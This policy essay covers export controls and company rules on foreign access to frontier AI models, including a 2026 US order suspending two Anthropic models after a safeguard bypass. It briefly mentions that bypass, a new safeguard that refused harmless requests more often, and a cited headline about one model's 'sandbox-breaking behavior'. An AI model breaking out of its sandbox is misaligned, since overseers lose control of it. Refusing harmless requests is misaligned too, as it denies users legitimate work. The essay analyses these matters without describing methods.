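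A partner is more likely to accept conditions, and to keep to them, if it gets something in return. The most useful guarantee is probably a notice period. A hospital that has built its work around a hosted model could move to another in six months, but not overnight. The supplier will not want to wait six months if someone is using the model to attack a power grid. A contract could therefore allow immediate suspension for theft or serious misuse by that customer, and require 180 days' notice for a change of policy. The partner could also ask for:

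- a written list of the grounds for suspension
- an auditor whom both sides accept, who sees the logs and reports only violations
- the right to keep using the current version of a model for a fixed time
- regular talks on easing the conditions as technology advances, as India obtained in 1987

Estonia's "digital embassy" is a precedent for sealed facilities. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. A supplier could ask for the same protection for its model weights and offer the host country equal treatment for data stored in the supplier's country. Marks doubts that many states would agree to host something they cannot see.

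A company can offer most of these terms itself, but it cannot promise that its government will respect them. The June 2026 order on two Claude models cut off foreign customers overnight, regardless of their contracts. An agreement between governments would be more reliable, though politics can disrupt that too. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to investigate whether an Abu Dhabi fund's purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals. That inquiry may be under way when G42's status comes up for renewal in April.

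## Withdrawing access already given

The June 2026 order on two Claude models overrode foreign companies' contracts, as an earlier American order had in 1982. That year the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment they had already agreed to sell for a Soviet gas pipeline. President Reagan lifted those controls after five months.

### The Siberian pipeline embargo

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling equipment for a pipeline that was to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban prevented General Electric from exporting patented rotors for compressors that West European companies were to supply. France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would keep supplying equipment.

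The ban did not clearly cover European subsidiaries of American companies, or European companies that made equipment under American licences. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982) records the State Department's reasons for opposing an extension to these companies. American diplomats were still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, and the department expected an extension to be "extremely divisive" at a time of high unemployment. It also called the legal authority over licensees "murky". In June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to both groups anyway.

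Allied governments ordered their companies to deliver. In Britain the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law that lets ministers forbid firms to comply with foreign trade measures. He told the House of Lords that the embargo interfered with existing contracts and was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). The European Community (1982) protested formally on 12 August. French, British, Italian and German companies defied the ban, and the United States retaliated by restricting American exports to them.

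The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) described the Europeans as "deeply angry", above all because the controls applied outside the United States and to deals already made. Western Europe wanted the gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil, and the equipment orders created jobs. According to a British minister in Hansard's *Siberian pipeline project* (1982), NATO's foreign ministers were united by October in wanting to settle the dispute quickly and prevent another. Reagan lifted the controls in November. Cogswell's legal analysis of the embargo notes that this ended any attempt to have the courts rule on its legality.

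The embargo failed largely because the equipment was in Europe. Washington could stop a factory in an allied country from delivering only if that country's government enforced the order, or at least did not forbid the factory to comply. Cutting off allies without their consent therefore divided the alliance and did not stop the deliveries.

An ally that loses hosted access to an AI model cannot order the service to continue. In 1982 Britain could order a British factory to ship compressors, but it has no authority over a server in Virginia. Washington can enforce the cut-off alone, and the ally can respond only later, for example by choosing other suppliers. If a copy of the weights were in the ally's own country, the situation would be closer to the 1982 case, because the host government could order the operator to keep running the model.

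### The June 2026 order

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026, the company released the first one only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers could also choose those partners together with officials. The section on these reviews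 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

On 9 June, long before the framework was due, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers because it could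 not check their nationality in real time. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, while Anthropic's other models kept running.

Talks in Washington reached an impasse the following week. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes at length. He exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5 in the exemption, and according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he wrote that other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice".

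OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had received no public order, but Mondaq reports that a developer that made this kind of release that day did so at the government's request.

#### What remained restricted

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that "a license is no longer required" for exports of either model, including deemed exports. This does not support S&P Global's (2026) description of the reversal as partial.

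Mythos 5 nevertheless remained hard to get, because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored access for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on the other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. A foreign bank in the programme might therefore still be waiting for Mythos 5 even though no licence was required.

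DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company published commitments to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, tell officials about serious bypasses of its safeguards, and supply computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless requests more often.

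### What prompted the order

The best-documented trigger for the order is a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that the order followed this report, but how the report reached the government is less certain. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon, who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call on 11 June and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to Congress in July. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true, though the government would then have had about a day to make its evaluation.

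A second reported trigger concerns a South Korean telecoms company. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that the additions included the Korean company, which had suspected ties to China, and that the affair had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* notes that the report relied on two anonymous White House officials.

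Wired later identified the operator as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The company earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, though its parent group has large Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. SK Telecom denies any link with China. A person close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company, and that Anthropic had done so quickly. The request is therefore fairly well established, but the alleged ties are not, and only anonymous officials connect them with the June order.

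The claim with the least support is that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, traces it to Semafor, which cited unnamed sources and could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials never raised the matter with it.

### The two accounts

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from unnamed officials, including one who accuses Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account comes from its public statements and people close to the company.

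| | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the bypass | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It was narrow and revealed minor flaws that other public models could find |
| Warning | Officials asked for cooperation for hours and used export controls as a last resort | Officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and no details in the first call |
| Response | Amodei, the chief executive, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
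| Testing before release | Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June executive order | The government helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release |
| Why only Anthropic | No other model on the market had reached the capability level of Mythos | The same standard would stop every developer's releases |

The public evidence on how serious the bypass was favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. Anthropic gave eight other models the hardest task in Amazon's report, and all eight completed it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Christakis adds in *The Anthropic episode* that some of the officials involved reportedly came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. But these comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a determined attacker might have got further. The government has not published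 an evaluation that would settle the question.

Outsiders have no way to tell whether Amodei refused to act. Everyone who has described the calls has a stake in the answer.

### The legal basis

The order raised a problem of scope, in addition to the unsettled question of whether access to a hosted model is an export. Lutnick cited section 4817 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies. An expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

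Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. But the requirement he imposed applied equally to a nurse in Toronto and a German engineer at Anthropic's offices. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section 744.22 odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government could answer that a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in France. That risk is a reason to check French accounts, and perhaps to suspend some while officials investigate, but it does not explain why the order did not apply to American accounts. The same agency could use a front company in Delaware.

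Christakis offers a more convincing explanation. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they turned to export controls, which apply to foreigners, because these were the fastest legal tool available. The alternatives were poor. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall an AI model in the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug.

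If this is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw access from everyone, and this worked only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A provider that had checked every customer's passport could have kept serving Americans, including criminals, while cutting off hospitals in allied countries.

The procedure also involved less review than an ordinary sale. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to. The executive order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not prevent the ban either, because it covers only the section on voluntary reviews.

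### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government on 23 June, is an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

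Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers Legion's use of the major questions doctrine an especially important part of its complaint. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any executive action of great economic or political significance. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

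Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order, so no judge ruled on them. The 1982 controls had ended without a ruling in the same way. A customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its access returns, so a government that withdraws such orders within weeks may never have to defend them. The threat of another order remains useful to the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework.

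### Reactions

French politicians from rival parties concluded that France depended too much on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for technology could be unplugged overnight. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched the model off while hospitals in Britain were piloting it. A European Commission spokesperson called for more technological sovereignty but said that measures should not discriminate against partners.

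Christakis disputes the widespread claim that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe, noting that Americans lost the models too. He adds that European authorities would have come under pressure to act on a credible warning. His first point holds for the initial two weeks but is weaker for the days after 26 June, when the exemption gave Mythos 5 back to American organisations while allied ones had to wait. The exemption helped foreigners who worked for eligible American employers, but not staff at allied organisations, such as the security team of a British hospital. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

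Many cybersecurity professionals opposed the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter that had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. On that view, the order deprived defenders of a tool while attackers still had close substitutes. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

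Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. This is a serious drawback, since the order began with a company reporting a flaw. If such reports usually lead to a worldwide shutdown, the next researcher may hesitate to make one.

Supporters of the order stressed the danger and the speed of the response. A Commerce spokesman said the department had addressed its concerns in just two weeks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also welcomed the order, but mainly as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein cites this dispute as a reason some saw the order as punishment. Sacks denied any connection.

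### Proposals for a regular procedure

Critics of the order mostly accept that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. They object that in June nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet or what would end the restriction.

#### Published criteria

Four members of Congress, two from each party, put this complaint to Lutnick on 18 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

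Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* more modestly proposes that Commerce publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. Is-informed letters often precede a public rule, so guidance would bring the June case closer to normal practice. Officials could publish it without waiting for Congress, but they could also change it at will.

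Anthropic is drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating a bypass by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Under the first criterion, a bypass that only gives results available from weaker models would score low. That is sensible, but Anthropic made the same argument in June, and a government would want its own experts to do the scoring.

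#### Graduated measures and time limits

Rasser proposes a new agency, created by statute, with four levels of response:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow bypass | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in the risk of misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required repair |
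| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The June case belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by the government's. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have provided remedies other than a shutdown.

The agency would have 72 hours to review the facts of a credible, acute threat. It could then issue a temporary order, and would have to give a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and courts could review the result. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only need to check one new claim. The emergency procedure therefore depends on a mandatory 30-day review before release, which the administration disclaimed on 2 June. It also depends on funding for the Center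 for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would do the technical work, which has about 30 staff.

In the June shutdown, the benefit of these deadlines would have been an independent check in the first three days. They would not necessarily have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days, because an agency that imposed a full ban after its first review could have kept it in place for longer than that before giving its reasons. If the threat had been real, attackers could also have used those first three days, so the agency would probably need power to impose narrow limits immediately, such as blocking one kind of request.

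#### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In a June essay, a few days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for government power to block dangerous releases, provided there was outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further and outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Most of these measures would apply before a model reaches customers. They would make emergencies less likely, but a foreign hospital would still need rules for when one occurs.

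Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He had already made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because a large developer can afford evaluators and months of testing that a small competitor may not be able to afford.

Rasser replies that the existing system is easier to capture. He argues that in June, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown with no independent check and no public record. (Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so its motives are unclear.) He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, fund it from taxes instead of industry fees, and have several accredited evaluators compete. These changes address the fear that established companies would control the agency, but they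 would not reduce the cost to small developers. Limiting mandatory review to models with the most dangerous abilities would help small developers more, because few of them can train such models.

#### Exemptions for allies

Rasser proposes that the United States and its allies first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. He hopes that a process with written reasons and court review would persuade allies to rely on American models again. His plan would take years, and allies could lose access again in the meantime.

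The June exemption suggests a quicker method. Its annex listed organisations, which a provider can identify much more easily than the nationality of each user. Washington and its allies could agree in advance on a similar list of hospitals, banks, network operators and government agencies that would keep access during an emergency unless the threat came from them. Allied governments could propose organisations and vouch for their security. The dispute over SK Telecom shows where they would disagree, because Washington may suspect that an operator Seoul trusts is a route to China. An agreed list would at least let the two governments argue about that company before an emergency, and Washington could remove the company from the list without cutting off every other user in South Korea.

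## How AI companies decide on foreign access

US law leaves most decisions about hosted access to the company that runs the model. An American provider can legally sell access to a shipping firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai, but it is not required to. AI companies have therefore written their own rules on which countries, owners and users to serve, and some are stricter than the government's.

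### Countries and owners

Companies usually start with a list of supported countries. Anthropic's terms of service bar use of its models in certain regions, including China. Users can evade these restrictions fairly easily. RTÉ notes that some people in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

A Chinese company can also buy through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic tried to stop this in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic's main reason was that China can legally compel its companies to share data or help its intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also feared that subsidiaries would use distillation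 to help their parents build competing models.

The threshold resembles the one in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, but Anthropic's rule covers many more companies because the owner does not have to be on a government list. It treats a Chinese-owned toy maker in Germany the same as a Chinese military supplier. That is crude, but Anthropic's main reason applies to both, because Beijing could give orders to either parent. A Chinese group might not avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent, because Anthropic also refuses organisations whose ownership structure puts them under control from an unsupported region. Customers cannot check how Anthropic judges control.

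TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes the ban as the first public rule of its kind from a major American AI company. The public rules of Anthropic's competitors had dealt mainly with where the customer was. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in China and other unsupported countries from connecting to its models. Google's 2025 list of countries where developers could use its Gemini models left out mainland China and Hong Kong. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said in 2024 that eligible Chinese customers could still use them through data centres outside mainland China.

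A customer whom the developer refuses may still be able to get the same model from a reseller. Anthropic keeps closer control of Mythos. To use it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, customers must link their cloud account with Anthropic and then apply to Anthropic for approval.

### Running models in other countries

Companies also choose whether to place model weights in foreign data centres. By 2024 Amazon's cloud was running Claude models in Frankfurt and Tokyo. In 2025 Google began to offer Gemini on machines in customers' own buildings, some with no internet connection, for governments and firms that have to keep their data in their own country. These arrangements let companies serve customers who could not lawfully send data to the United States, but they also increase the risk that the weights will be stolen.

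Some customers may care less about where the weights are stored than about who keeps their prompts. Anthropic is testing a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure and automatically checks them there for misuse. The system was in private beta with companies such as Salesforce and Stripe in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It would meet part of the demand for local control without moving the weights, though Anthropic could still end the service.

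### Project Glasswing

No law required Anthropic to hold back the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026), the only recipient outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute.

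Members could use the model only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and, in May, let members share their findings with outsiders such as regulators and the maintainers of affected software. By early June, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied software to other organisations, so a foreign hospital could benefit from the fixes without having access itself.

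Anthropic did not name the new members or say how many were foreign. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, lists 15 foreign countries, including Canada, Britain, India and Japan, as well as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It also names the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. If each of the other countries supplied at least one member, at least 19 of the 150 were foreign or international bodies, and the true number is probably higher. Admission did not guarantee access, since ENISA had not yet agreed terms and Anthropic cut off a telecoms company, reportedly SK Telecom, at the government's request.

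#### From selection to application

Glasswing could not grow indefinitely by invitation. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and in October it opened Mythos to applicants through an expanded vetting scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

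| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

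Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, and for the upper two tiers they must confirm that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic generally retains users' data to look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not send prompts to the model. These rules make it harder for an approved firm to pass access to someone Anthropic would refuse.

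The tiers depend on the applicant's work and security, and a driving licence is enough to prove identity, so Anthropic may not learn an applicant's nationality. But the US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. A French grid operator might hesitate to apply because it would have to tell Anthropic, and presumably American officials, about the attacks it plans on its own network.

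### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had less freedom to choose its first customers for GPT-5.6. In June 2026, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

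OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, fewer than half the number Glasswing started with.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release but opposed making them the default, partly because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to the June order that Anthropic had received.

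The model went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not list them. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, since OpenAI needed no permission.

That denial makes the arrangement hard to challenge. A foreign bank that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could not sue over a licence requirement, because none existed. It could only complain to OpenAI, which was following a request. Anthropic's customers were cut off more severely, but the government had at least put its demand in a letter that a court could review.

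### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. American developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, so it has no right to them. It had access to Mythos Preview from the start and later tested Mythos 5.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the UK's safety testing institute, although American testers had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that month. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States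 had the model.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models, all released on 22 September. A US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release only a few weeks earlier. That is consistent with the official's statement if American agencies had finished testing Astra first.

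The official's other explanation was that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but a weak one for withholding a model until after its release, when the company's ordinary customers already have it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes how Narayan lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".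 The institute then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November. By December the institute had therefore regained early access to Anthropic's models, but it still had no right to that access.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA waited much longer for its first model. After weeks of lobbying by the European Commission, Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then argued for months about its type and scope. One open issue was what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return, because that access could also create a security risk. The June order further complicated the talks.

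On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. According to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, so the agency did not depend on Anthropic alone.

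Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that ENISA left AI out of the threat rating in its assessment of EU cybersecurity, published in November, because it was still evaluating AI's effects. Access to Mythos in April would have given the agency five more months to study those effects. As of early December, the latest version ENISA is known to have is Mythos 5, which is two versions behind the newest.

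Britain probably did better because its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates such models, and developers can use its findings to fix faults before release. The EU regulates American technology companies more heavily than Britain does, which may make them wary of giving EU agencies early access. Britain also lobbied the White House, which by September had more influence over the outcome than the companies did.

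### What the companies gain and risk

Revenue gives companies a strong reason to serve foreign customers. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The rule on Chinese ownership cost the company revenue, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. Each $100 million was less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue, which was then running at more than $5 billion. Refusing allied customers would cost far more. The rule also benefits Anthropic commercially by keeping out some companies that might copy Claude and sell a cheaper substitute.

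Legal liability favours caution, because a company that supplies a restricted party can face a penalty like the $140 million Cadence paid, while refusing a lawful customer usually costs only the sale. It is less settled who would pay if a foreign customer used a model to damage a third party, which is another reason to refuse doubtful applicants. A company's reputation can suffer whether it grants or refuses access. An attack by a Glasswing member would embarrass Anthropic, but it is also embarrassing for the company to leave out a British institute whose tests help show that its models are safe.

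In 2026, AI companies gave more weight to pressure from their home government than to gaining foreign customers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request while objecting to the practice. Anthropic had particular reason to avoid another dispute. Gold reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* that the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after a disagreement over military uses. Anthropic sued over the label. A company that sells to the government, and may need its approval for the next model, can hardly refuse an official request.

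### Should companies decide?

Companies can process far more customers than a licensing office can. At its 2025 rate, BIS would need more than six years to process licence applications from 200,000 organisations seeking advanced cyber tools. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days. It can also monitor how customers use the model and grant limited access where an official would have to approve or refuse a sale. Its ownership rule excludes subsidiaries of Chinese companies that US law lets it serve.

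Restricting access to a model gives little protection if a competitor sells the same capability. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos, and might release them without safeguards. Companies also have a stake in these decisions. Anthropic negotiated with the EU over access to public systems while deciding whether to let an EU agency examine its model. Applicants that Anthropic rejects for the verification programme may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic reviews the case again. Foreign governments have even less recourse when a company is acting on a private request from the US government.

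Companies seem better placed than governments to judge ordinary customers, provided they publish their criteria and explain refusals. Access for allied governments' testers is a matter of foreign policy, and governments should settle it openly. The United States could agree with Britain and the European Union on a maximum head start for American agencies, such as the 30 days in the June executive order on voluntary testing. After that, a developer could share the model with allied testers without asking again. If the developer released the model sooner, allied testers would get it the same day.

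## Checking whether the controls work

A government that refuses a licence seldom learns what the refusal achieved. The item may have leaked to a rival anyway, or the rival may have gained the same capability without it. Even if the control slowed the rival, the delay may have been too short to justify the harm to exporters and allies. Testing each of these possibilities requires different evidence, and people who argue about whether export controls "work" are often talking about different ones.

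### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. The machines had nine axes of movement, so a shipyard could use them to shape large propellers precisely. A smoother propeller creates fewer bubbles as it turns and is harder to detect with sonar. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controllers. The machines reached the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four smaller machines with five axes.

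CoCom's rules banned these sales, so the companies lied about them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for civilian use. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were parts for that model, and both governments allowed the shipments.

The authorities learned of the sale from an insider, Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a trading company involved in the deal and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They pursued the matter seriously only in 1987, after American pressure and after Norwegian investigators had found evidence.

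By then the time limit for prosecuting the main sale had passed. In March 1988 a Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, for related exports and gave two employees suspended sentences. The commercial penalties were much heavier. Japan barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and its parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg subsidiary for three years, and barred most US government purchases from their parent companies.

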